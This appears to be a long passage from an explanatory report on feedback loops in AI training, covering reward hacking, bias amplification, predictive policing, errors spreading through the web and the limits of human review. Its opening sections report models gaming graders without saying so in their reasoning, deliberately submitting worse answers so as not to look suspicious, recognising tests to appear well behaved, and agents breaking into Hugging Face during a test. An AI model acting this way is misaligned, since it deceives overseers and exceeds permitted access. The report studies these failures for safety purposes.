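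A developer can partly avoid this by keeping one monitor out of the reward, so that training doesn't directly favour cheating that the monitor misses. That monitor can still fail for other reasons. In Højmark and colleagues' targeted tests, the two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of the records, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of the records, the model took such actions without reasoning openly about the grader.

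Some models have also adjusted their behaviour to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Højmark and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 could recognise a test of reward-seeking and choose the answer that made it look well behaved.

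Reward-seeking may be harder to see than any particular cheat. Meinke argues that competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight and badly once they expect graders to be absent or easy to fool. As long as the grader is good, there may be no bad behaviour for a reviewer to find, however many records they read. As an example of what can follow, Meinke cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had presumably never rewarded that action, but the agents took it in pursuit of a high score.

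### Remedies that have worked

Beam's developers trained the model to give better answers in conversation, using another model to score them. In the first version, quality peaked early and then collapsed as Beam exploited the scoring model. The developers dealt with this reward hacking by repeatedly comparing the automatic score with human judgement. They switched to a stronger scoring model and added two graders that penalised common ways of gaming the score, such as padding an answer or asking for clarification instead of answering. They weighted each penalty by how well it matched human labels.

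Every two weeks, people also rated new answers from the latest versions of the model to 200 to 300 prompts. The developers regard these ratings as the only reliable way to detect when the score stops matching people's preferences. Quality rose throughout the final version of the training. The automatic test predicted that people would prefer Beam's answers to those of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in 56.5 percent of comparisons, and human raters preferred them in 56.3 percent. This is good evidence that the score still matched what people liked, but it can't rule out flaws that both the test and the raters missed.

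Fixing the formatting problem took a smaller change. An answer now earned a reward only if it passed the program's check and a model judged that it addressed the request.

Even a model trained to find misbehaviour can hack its reward. Rosu and Wang (2026, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. With the first two scoring methods, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. Training also had to include models without hidden behaviours, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. When half of the training used such models, its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 percent, and its audits matched those of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

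Developers can also reward good behaviour directly. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction, including under pressure, and found that it improved on tests unlike the training data. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. After training, the model was also harder to push into bad behaviour by assigning it a hostile persona. The effect was much weaker in the other models tested. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

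## Which harms persist because nobody inside the loop pays for them?

Beam's developers had a strong reason to stop reward hacking, because users would have disliked the answers it produced. Other harms fall on people who have no part in training or buying the model. If such a harm is also unconstraining, meaning it doesn't hinder the process that causes it, the people who could fix it may have no reason to, even when outsiders can see it clearly.

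### Patrols that create their own evidence

The classic example, predictive policing, predates ChatGPT. Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers. The officers record the crimes they find there, and those records help decide where the next patrols go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied this loop with a simple mathematical model.

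Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, with the same crime rate, but the police start with six crime records from A and four from B. Each day an officer visits one district, and the chance of visiting a district equals its share of the records. Whenever the officer finds a crime, that district gets another record. The table shows what can happen over the next three records.

| Next three records | Chance | A's share of all records afterwards |
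|---|---|---|
| All from A | 25% | 69% |
| Two from A, one from B | 38% | 62% |
| One from A, two from B | 27% | 54% |
| All from B | 9% | 46% |

A's share stays at 60 percent on average, so the early difference doesn't tend to grow, but nothing corrects it either. Ensign and colleagues use a known result to show that the share settles at a random level, with probabilities that depend only on the starting records. In this example, A has about a one in six chance of ending up with more than 75 percent of the patrols and a one in four chance of ending up with less than half. If the officer had chosen a district each day by coin toss, the records would eventually have shown that the two were equal.

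A small real difference in crime leads to a more extreme result. If officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to district A and 11 percent of visits to district B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B. But with ten records from each district at the start and one visit a day, B's share of the patrols would take about 37 years to reach 60 percent, ignoring chance.

The loop concentrates patrols in one district much faster if old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime and giving each record a 1 percent chance of expiring every round. Matching patrols to the estimates would have sent 56.7 percent of them to the district with more drug crime, but the simulation ended up sending nearly all of them there.

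Residents' crime reports limit the damage because they enter the records even when no officer is nearby. If these reports count as much as officers' own findings, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district a share of about 60 percent, only 3 points too high. But this assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere and that patrols don't affect how much they report.

A simple fix, at least in theory, is to discard a larger share of the records from places that officers visit more. Suppose A gets 900 visits and B gets 100, and officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to each. That produces 90 records from A and 10 from B. If the software discards 90 percent of A's records and 10 percent of B's, nine remain from each. In simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct split, although the results were noisy.

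A police force that judges the software by crimes found per visit would have no reason to apply this fix. When the crime rates are equal, officers find as many crimes with a lopsided split as with an even one. When the rates are 10 and 11 percent, sending every officer to B raises the success rate slightly. The harm falls on residents, since people in one district face more arrests and victims in the other get less protection.

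The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac in which PredPol, a widely used predictive policing program, marked mostly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. Lum and Isaac simulated what PredPol would do with Oakland's records, so their result is evidence about the software, not about how the police behaved.

### When bias improves accuracy

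Models that label or generate data can exaggerate a bias, and the biased model may score higher on accuracy, the usual measure of quality. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a model that tags photos of women who work in hospitals. Suppose two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the photos shows which is which. A model that calls every woman a nurse is right 67 percent of the time. A model that says "nurse" at random for two thirds of the photos keeps the proportions correct but is right only 56 percent of the time. A developer who wants the highest accuracy will choose the model that tags every woman as a nurse, and if people post its tags online, the next model learns from a dataset in which fewer women are labelled as doctors.

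Taori and Hashimoto also calculated how far this can go when people keep adding labels of their own. Suppose a model exaggerates a bias in its training data by at most δ, and this limit doesn't rise as the dataset grows. If each round adds *m* labels from people and *k* from the model, the total exaggeration never exceeds

δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*.

The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ if it supplies four fifths. In the second case, a model that exaggerates by 1 percentage point can never drift more than 5 points from the original data, however many rounds follow.

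That guarantee is useless when the model exaggerates a lot from the start. In one experiment, a model labelled who was doing what in photos of everyday activities. For activities where women made up about 70 percent of the human labels, the first model labelled 90 percent of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95 percent if the model supplied half of the new labels and 97 percent if it supplied four fifths. For activities with mostly male labels, the model's labels drifted towards men.

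In another experiment, half of the images showed dogs. The model's share of "dog" labels rose by less than 1 percentage point over 90 rounds, while its overall accuracy improved because the dataset kept growing. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed this drift. Not every bad trait grows. When GPT-2 completed sentences from a collection of toxic texts, 14.5 percent of its completions were toxic both at the start and 13 rounds later, as long as the researchers used a generation method close to plain sampling.

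Two later studies found more serious effects. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) ran chains of image generators and classifiers on CelebA, a set of face photographs. When each generation learned from both the images and the labels of the one before, accuracy dropped by 15 percent and the minority group disappeared. Choosing training examples so that every group was represented reduced the unfairness, but a developer can do this only after deciding which groups to track. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* found that GPT-2, trained repeatedly on political news it had generated, leaned further to the right each time. Three remedies, including keeping the old data, failed to stop this, even when they prevented model collapse.

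### Newer tests on language models

All of those experiments used models old or small by current standards, and results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. The strongest warning comes from Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. They then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had written itself, each starting with the opening words of a real one.

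After each round, the model read real biographies and chose each person's profession from two similar options, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap score is the squared difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women in each profession, averaged across professions, so zero means no difference. The score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model became better at recognising female nurses relative to male nurses, and male professors relative to female professors.

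Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before ordinary measures show any damage. They base this partly on perplexity, which improved over the five rounds, but they measured it on the model's own training data, where an improvement means little. Accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, fell from 42 to 32 percent in the same run, so a standard benchmark would also have revealed a problem.

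A version in which the model did not carry its training over from one round to the next supports the conclusion better. After one round, the gap score had risen to 17.5, while MMLU accuracy was unchanged. But the scores fluctuated a lot, and the gap was back at 14.2 in the third round. In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and ended at 13.5, close to where it had started, but by then the model was doing no better than guessing on MMLU.

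Bias may also stop growing on its own. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) tracked gender bias through three rounds of instructions written by a small Google model, and describes a level that the bias approaches regardless of where it starts. Such a loop would make a fair dataset more biased and a very biased one less biased.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* provides the best evidence against runaway growth. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, contempt for humanity or a superstitious belief in luck, and then trained each new model on the previous one's output. They counted a trait as amplified if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in the fourth round or later. This happened in only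 12 of the 270 trials in which models trained on documents.

Those cases were also fragile. In one setup, belief in luck grew when training started with 24 examples of the trait, but with 26 examples it had almost vanished by the sixth round. When a trait did grow strongly, the text usually became incoherent in a way users would quickly notice. One model, for example, ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis.

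The exception was preference training, in which the model learns to favour some answers over others. When Roe and colleagues continually trained one model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model, several traits reliably grew, and the answers often stayed fairly coherent. When they restarted from the original model each round, the growth mostly disappeared. This suggests developers should be most careful with models they keep updating on user preferences.

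The results show that, with enough training examples, a trait could last for at least 20 rounds at about the same strength. If a developer overlooked a mild bias in the first model, it might still be there in the twentieth, and comparing each model with the one before would show no change.

### When badly served users leave

A model can also change who supplies its data. People it serves badly may stop using it, so the developer collects fewer of their questions, and the next model serves them even worse.

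Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. In each round it satisfies 95 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B, and everyone else leaves. After five rounds, about 619 users from A and 66 from B remain. Group B's share has fallen from 20 to about 10 percent, but average satisfaction has risen from 92 to almost 94 percent, although the chatbot hasn't improved for anyone. Losing customers gives the developer some incentive to fix the problem. But more of the lost users belonged to A than to B, and a survey of the remaining users would make the chatbot look better than before.

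Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated part of this process with news articles. They had no access to data on real users, so they treated left-leaning articles as the badly served group and reduced their share by a fixed amount each round. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B then continued a balanced set of articles. Over three rounds, the share of its continuations that leaned right rose from 56 to 71 percent. When the model trained on real articles in the same changing mix, the share reached only 60 percent, so most of the shift came from the synthetic text.

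The effect was weaker when each round restarted from the original model, at 65 percent for synthetic text and 61 percent for real text. Like the results from Roe and colleagues, this suggests that continual updating strengthens the effect. Wang and colleagues reduced the bias by generating several answers to each prompt, choosing among them with a score that accounted for bias, and drawing more data from the disadvantaged group.

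They also found that one kind of unfairness, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics questions, shrank. This isn't necessarily good news, because the gap can also shrink when answers to the easy questions get worse.

### Machine errors in the public record

The same unequal incentives apply to errors that reach books, newspapers and search results, where people and later models can pick them up. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) collected early examples, including fake travel guides on Amazon and news websites written almost entirely by AI. Advertising funded some of those websites, and search engines sent readers to them. A publisher paid for each visit earns money whether or not the article is true, while a traveller who trusts a fake guide is harmed by its mistakes.

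Image searches for baby peacocks are a less serious example. Wyllie and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Shah and Bender on unrealistic AI-generated images that had come to dominate the results. Anyone who has raised peacocks would recognise the mistake, but people usually search for a picture of an animal because they don't know what it looks like. The users most likely to see the false images are therefore among the least able to report them.

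Errors in newspapers matter more, because readers and AI developers both treat newspapers as fairly reliable. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 100 articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. It found at least one invented claim in 41 percent of the AI articles and 5 percent of the human ones. Typical errors were made-up quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates. The two groups may also have differed in subject or in the quality of the newspaper, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

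The researchers found these errors by checking articles by hand, which few readers will do. A reader who doesn't know that a model wrote the article has even less reason to suspect a made-up quotation, and the person misquoted may never see it. If someone does complain, the newspaper can correct its website, but the correction doesn't reach a model that has already trained on the old version.

Errors can also be hard to trace to their origin. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) simulated a news market in which models rewrite human articles. The rewrites stayed close in meaning to the originals but tended to omit source information. A later reader, or a filter that looks for independent confirmation, could then count one reporter's error as two independent reports.

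### Is the web becoming less accurate?

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found no decline in the web's overall accuracy as AI articles spread, though we would expect one if those articles contain so many errors. They took 33 monthly samples of English-language web pages from August 2022 to May 2025 and compared the amount of AI text in each month with several measures of quality.

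A model extracted up to five factual claims per page, and people checked them for accuracy. The share of claims that the checkers refuted did not rise with the amount of AI text. It fell slightly, with a correlation of −0.19, but chance could easily produce a correlation of that size.

This is useful evidence against the idea that AI has flooded the web with obvious falsehoods, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate increase. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles. If each of them did this once, the test covered at most 250 articles, or seven or eight articles and fewer than 40 claims a month. If the share of false claims had doubled from 2 to 4 percent, the checkers would have found one or two a month instead of fewer than one. The error rate also left out claims for which the checkers found too little evidence, and errors about obscure subjects are especially likely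 to be left out for this reason.

Dolezal and colleagues found less variety in meaning. Pages were more alike in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47), and AI pages were on average 33 percent more similar to each other than human pages were. AI pages also scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant change in the variety of writing styles, although 83 percent of the Americans surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. All these correlations compare months, so anything else that changed on the web over the same period could have affected them.

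### Newer models know more, but less than a search

Models themselves have become more varied. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different ways and divided the answers into 70 million claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated the effective number of different claims, which gives rare claims less weight. If a model makes four claims equally often, the effective number is four. If it makes one of them 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent, the number is about 1.2.

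By this measure, newer models were more varied than older ones in every family except Qwen. These models appeared between 2022 and 2025, while AI text was spreading across the web, so this is good evidence against the fear that each generation must contain less knowledge than the last. But the most varied model, GPT-5, had an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the top results of a simple Google search. Letting models read search results made their answers more varied, though this benefit could disappear if AI text makes up most of the results.

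Invented claims raise the measure of variety just as true ones do, so a high number doesn't show that the answers are accurate. Wright and colleagues also left out obscure topics, so we can't tell from their study whether models have forgotten rare cases. The knowledge was also unequal. For five of the eight countries studied, the models' English answers reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia, and the reverse was never true. An English speaker who asks about another country's history is unlikely to notice what is missing, and the people who would notice may never see the answer.

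### Who pays and who complains?

Developers have acted quickly against some feedback loops that threatened their own products. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google's researchers began watermarking their translation model's output because they worried that later versions would train on it. Bad translations would have made Google's next model worse, so the company had an interest in finding them. The watermark helps keep those translations out of training, but it doesn't correct them for the people who read them.

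Users complained about OpenAI's goblins. But when an AI-written report leaves out a patient's disease, as in the medical experiment by He and colleagues, the patient may not know that a model was involved. The hospital might eventually pay if the patient sues, but the developer of the next model may not hear about it.

In hiring, such a harm can be hard to recognise even for someone who suspects it. Suppose a model screens 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women and recommends 50 percent of the men but only 45 percent of the women. It rejects 550 women, 500 of whom would have been rejected even at the men's rate. A rejected woman therefore has only about a one in eleven chance of having lost out because of the bias, and she couldn't tell from her own rejection whether she had. The employer still gets 950 qualified candidates and has no reason to complain. If the company later trains a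 new model on the people it hired, the bias can carry over.

Someone with all 2,000 results could compare the two rates, although a difference of 5 points in a group of this size is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The applicants don't have those results. The employer and the developer may, but the bias does them almost no harm, so they have little reason to look unless a law, a court or a journalist gives them one.

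## How much can people still review, and what can stand in for them?

Even a developer with a strong reason to look for hidden harm can read only a tiny part of a modern training dataset. One trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year reads 30 million words, so one trillion tokens would take about 25,000 working years. The 8 trillion synthetic tokens that DatologyAI generated for Trinity would take 200,000. A team of 100 full-time readers could cover 0.4 percent of one trillion tokens in a year.

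### How large does a sample have to be?

Reading a sample works better than these figures suggest, because the number of items a reviewer must read depends on how common the flaw is and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. The visibility formula gives a reviewer a 95 percent chance of finding a flaw after reading about 3/(*pd*) random items, where *p* is the share of items affected and *d* is the chance of recognising an affected one. The table assumes that each item has 500 words and takes two minutes to read.

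| How common the flaw is | How often the reviewer recognises it | Items to read for a 95% chance of finding it | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Always | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | Always | 300,000 | 5 working years |
| 1 in 100,000 | Half the time | 600,000 | 10 working years |
| 1 in 100,000 | One time in ten | 3 million | 50 working years |

A reviewer can read an item in two minutes but can rarely check it in that time. If checking requires looking up a dose or running a program and takes 20 minutes per item, even the 300,000 items in the second row would take one reviewer 50 years.

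By the same formula, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random items and finds no flaws can be 95 percent confident that flaws they would recognise affect less than 0.3 percent of the dataset. A dataset of a billion items could still contain nearly 3 million with such flaws.

Reviewers can find rare flaws with much less reading if they choose where to look. Suppose a flaw affects one item in 100,000, but all the affected items are in the 1 percent of the data that deals with medicine. The flaw then affects one medical item in 1,000, so a reviewer needs to read about 3,000 medical items instead of 300,000 random ones. An imperfect automatic filter can also help. If it marks 1 percent of the dataset as suspicious and that 1 percent contains 80 percent of the flawed items, the reviewer needs to read about 3,750 marked items. Both methods depend on someone guessing correctly where the flaw might be,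 so a team that uses them still needs a random sample to look for flaws that nobody expected.

### More code than people can check

In software, the amount of material can quickly outgrow the people who review it. *Anthropic admite* (iMasters, 2026), an article on a Brazilian site for programmers, reports that Claude wrote less than 10 percent of the code Anthropic added to its products in February 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. By September the figure was over 90 percent, according to the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) adds that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

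Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code. Reviewing 45 times as much code at the same speed and just as thoroughly would take 45 hours a day. An engineer who now spends four hours a day on review could read about 9 percent of it. The real gap may be smaller, because Anthropic doesn't specify what counts as a contribution, and some of the new code may be routine and need little attention.

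Much of the work behind the code also happens without a person watching. The Associated Press reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). Claude led 26 percent of the research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. If each agent produced 10,000 words of records a day, reading them all would take 2,500 people eight hours a day.

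More time would not solve the whole problem, because reviewers also miss flaws in code they do read. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily better at finding them. The study is old, but it is relevant because the developers missed holes even though they knew to look for them and the application was small enough to read.

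Automatic reviewers can read everything, and some are very good at finding obvious problems, such as the cheats in Vaid's experiments. But they may be too lenient with code they wrote themselves, as GPT-5 was in the tests by Pombal and colleagues.

A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers miss the same flaws. Suppose a person misses 50 percent of flaws and an AI reviewer misses 10 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 5 percent of flaws get past both. If the person also misses every flaw that the AI reviewer misses, 10 percent get past both, the same as with the AI reviewer alone.

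### When a flaw spreads but gets harder to recognise

A flaw that spreads from one generation to the next should become easier to find, unless reviewers also get worse at recognising it. Suppose a reviewer audits 1,000 random items in each generation. A flaw affects one item in 100,000 at the start, and its frequency doubles every generation. The table shows the chance that the reviewer finds the flaw in a single audit, depending on how their chance of recognising an affected item changes.

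| Doublings so far | Affected items per million | Recognition stays perfect | Recognition falls by 30% each generation | Recognition halves each generation | Recognition falls to a third each generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 80 | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 320 | 27% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 1,280 | 72% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.06% |

If auditors always recognize the flaw when they see it, the eight audits up to the seventh doubling have a combined chance of about 92 percent of finding it. If their chance of recognizing it halves each generation, the combined chance is about 8 percent. Even after 16 doublings, when the flaw would affect about two thirds of the data, a single audit would have only a 1 percent chance of finding it. If the chance of recognizing it instead falls to a third of its previous level each generation, the chance of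 ever finding the flaw is about 3 percent, however many generations the audits continue.

If a flaw's frequency is multiplied by *g* each generation and the chance of recognising it is multiplied by *s*, the flaw becomes harder to find when *g* × *s* is less than one. To keep the same chance of finding it, the team must multiply its sample by 1/(*gs*) every generation. For example, if the frequency doubles each generation while the chance of recognition falls to a third of its previous value, the sample has to grow by half each time, from 1,000 items to about 17,000 after seven generations.

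Real recognition rates won't follow such a smooth curve. They may fall when a model starts making its mistakes in confident, well-formed sentences, or when training penalises only the cheats that a monitor catches. They may also jump back up, as they did when the all-synthetic model in Keisha and colleagues' experiment began to produce gibberish.

A team can measure its recognition rate by hiding known flaws among the items under review, without telling the reviewers where they are. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50, their true rate for flaws of this kind is probably between 67 and 89 percent. Repeating the test with flaws from each new model would show whether the rate is falling. The test can't measure how well reviewers recognize a flaw that nobody on the team has thought of, or a signal that no single item contains.

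### What could replace human reading?

Developers have several ways to look for harm without reading most of the data, and each looks for something different.

| Substitute | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen test made from real data | Losses in the subjects it covers | Losses in other subjects |
| Separate scores for rare cases | Losses that disappear in an average | Rare cases that nobody put on the list |
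| Records of data origin | Which datasets and models a known flaw may have reached | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
| Watermarks and AI-text detectors | Text that a model wrote | Whether the text is correct |
| Corpus screening | Datasets with the statistical signs of model text | Errors in text with normal statistics |
| Forecasts from training data | Known kinds of misbehaviour, before training | Unknown kinds, and probably signals without meaning |
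| Monitoring of training runs | Suspicious behaviour as it happens | Behaviour that looks normal to the monitor |

These substitutes supplement external checks such as compilers and proof checkers, which test specific properties without human review.

### Frozen tests and rare cases

A frozen test is a set of questions with answers from real data that stays the same for every generation, so it doesn't drift with the model. Its error rate depends mainly on its size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 60 percent on one rare disease, a team needs about 80 cases of the disease if the old and new models answer the same questions, or about 160 if each model gets different cases. Detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent takes about 1,100 cases per model, more than many hospitals will have for a rare disease.

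Testing many categories also produces false alarms. If a team scores 1,000 rare diseases separately and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for each, about 50 will seem to have changed even if none has. The team can retest those 50 on new cases, which is far less work than reading the training data. But testing 1,000 diseases with 80 cases each requires 80,000 real cases with reliable answers, so most teams will have to test only the diseases for which a mistake would do the most harm.

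A frozen test can also become less useful as models change. If its questions get into the training data, the score may rise because the model has memorised the answers. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem along with external validity (whether a test result carries over to real use). The company therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour.

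### Records and laws on data origin

Once someone has found a flaw by other means, records of where the training data came from narrow the search for its source. If a faulty teacher model wrote 1 percent of a trillion-token dataset, a record reduces the material to examine to 10 billion tokens. One person would still need 250 working years to read that much, but developers could remove it without reading it and train again.

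A record of how a filter made its decisions is useful too. *SynthSentry*, the screening method for synthetic data, comes with software that records the threshold for each run, the models that scored the text, and the measurements behind every rejection, with a field for the role that approved the run. Years later, a developer could use this record to find out why a certain kind of text is missing from a model's training data.

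Laws now require some documentation of this kind. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data and the models that generated it. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training datasets and disclose whether they used synthetic data generation.

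These summaries could help outsiders spot a teacher model that many developers share. But neither law requires a public record of each document's origin, and developers can't disclose where web text came from if they don't know. No single error rate applies to such records, because their accuracy depends on who keeps them.

### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is a pattern that a developer builds into a model's output so that a program can later identify the text as the model's. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Someone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured halves. A 200-word text without a watermark would contain about 100 of these words by chance, and fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more.

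The rate of false alarms can therefore be very low. But a watermark can't identify text from models that don't use it, and rewriting a text with another model can remove the watermark. A developer can use one to keep its own translations out of its next dataset, as Google's researchers did, but it will miss most of the output of other companies' models.

AI-text detectors work without the original model's involvement. They rely on machine-written text tending to be unusually predictable to a language model. According to the survey of earlier methods in *SynthSentry*, DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and measures how much less likely the passage becomes, while Binoculars compares the scores of two closely related models. This comparison corrects for some subjects being easier to predict than others.

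In Pew's study of the web, the detector Open Pangram wrongly flagged about 1 percent of human-written pages as AI-generated. That error rate is low enough for measuring a trend, but it matters for filtering. The detector flagged only slightly more than 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages in 2026, so a developer who removed every flagged page from those sites might be removing mostly human text. Filtering with a perfect detector would still remove correct machine translations and keep false claims written by people.

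### Screening a dataset before training

*SynthSentry* attempts to judge a whole dataset of unknown origin instead of one document at a time. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases become rarer, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The score is the distance between these measurements and those of a sample from before AI text was common. The distance accounts for how much each measurement normally varies and how the measurements correlate, so two measurements that carry the same information don't count twice.

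The results are encouraging in a narrow sense. In a test with four small text generators, a randomly chosen generated document scored higher than a randomly chosen human-written one 81 to 97 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random scoring. But the test used only 12 documents of each kind per generator, and repeating it could change a result by 5 to 15 percentage points.

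False alarms depended heavily on how the researchers set the threshold. With a simple method that was supposed to flag 5 percent of clean documents, *SynthSentry* flagged 21 percent of encyclopedic, legal and clinical ones, because these kinds of text are naturally repetitive and so look synthetic. When the researchers set the threshold using a separate set of clean documents, the rate fell to between 4 and 7 percent in every subject. But most of the "clean" documents were generated from templates, so the rate for real medical records is still unknown.

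If false alarms led a developer to throw out a fifth of the real clinical records, the data could lose its only mentions of some rare diseases, which is the kind of harm the filter was supposed to prevent.

An experiment on filtering found a similar risk. The researchers mixed eight invented facts with text from a small chat model, removed the highest-scoring pieces, and trained another model on the rest. The model learned seven of the facts both without filtering and with up to 60 percent of the pieces removed. At 75 percent it learned only five, because the filter had begun to delete the facts. The synthetic text had done no measurable harm before filtering, so the experiment can't show whether filtering would repair such harm.

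Computing time is another obstacle. On a single processor core, without the usual speedups, screening a billion tokens would take 3,700 to 7,000 hours. A person would need 50,000 hours to read the same text, so the program is only about 7 to 14 times as fast on that setup. Running the slow language-model check only on borderline pieces cut the computation by about 62 percent. The researchers had no graphics chips, which would probably make the screening much faster.

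The score hasn't had its most important test, which is whether it can distinguish a dataset that has been through five generations from one that has been through only one, because all the synthetic text came from hand-written templates or a single round of generation. The method also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to hide synthetic text.

### Predicting misbehaviour from the data

Developers would often prefer to know what a dataset will do to a model before training on it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems can predict this. They trained 17 models on up to 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, before and after training. A forecaster then estimated the chance that a given dataset would clearly increase a given behaviour in a given model. The final test used the five most capable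 models and a separate group of datasets, none of which had been used to build the forecaster.

Leading models did poorly at this when the researchers just showed them 100 examples and asked for a probability. They scored between 48 and 65 percent on the same scale, where 50 percent is chance. Models that forecast their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance.

Dividing the task into steps worked much better, scoring 80 percent. An AI agent searched the dataset, read 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and wrote a short report on suspicious patterns. Another model used the report to rate how consistently the data encouraged each kind of bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined four numbers: the strongest of these ratings, the rating for the behaviour in question, how often that behaviour had appeared in earlier experiments, and how prone the model already was to it.

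The method still makes many mistakes. It was right 69.7 percent of the time on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, but only about 22 percent of cases in the full test were harmful. If it is equally good at recognising both kinds, it would flag about 39 of every 100 cases, of which about 15 would be harmful, and miss about 7 other harmful cases. A team could use such forecasts to decide what to read first, but it would be unwise to skip further checks before training on a dataset just because the forecast was favourable.

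Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to filter individual examples. They mixed harmless questions and answers with two kinds of harmful data: business advice that flattered the user and deliberately bad programming answers. An AI classifier found more of the harmful examples when it was given the forecast, and the forecast partly corrected its tendency to overlook the bad programming answers.

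On real training data the benefit was less certain. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection that had already passed OpenAI's content filter, and compared several ways of removing examples. In multiple-choice tests, filtering with forecasts gave or tied for the best result on all four models, but it wasn't consistently better than deleting the same number of examples at random. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the measured increase in bad behaviour was 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without filtering, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

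The datasets in the study were also tiny. An agent that reads 100 examples covers a tenth of a 1,000-example dataset but almost none of a trillion-token one. Because the forecast starts from reading the text, it would probably miss a trait that passes through meaningless patterns in lists of numbers.

### Monitoring training runs

In reinforcement learning there may be no finished dataset to inspect beforehand, so developers have to watch the model as it trains. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several automatic layers. The first is activation probes, small programs that look for patterns in a model's internal values. Then a model reviews the agent's work, an agent investigates, and a further automatic investigation follows. People respond last, ideally before an incident gets worse.

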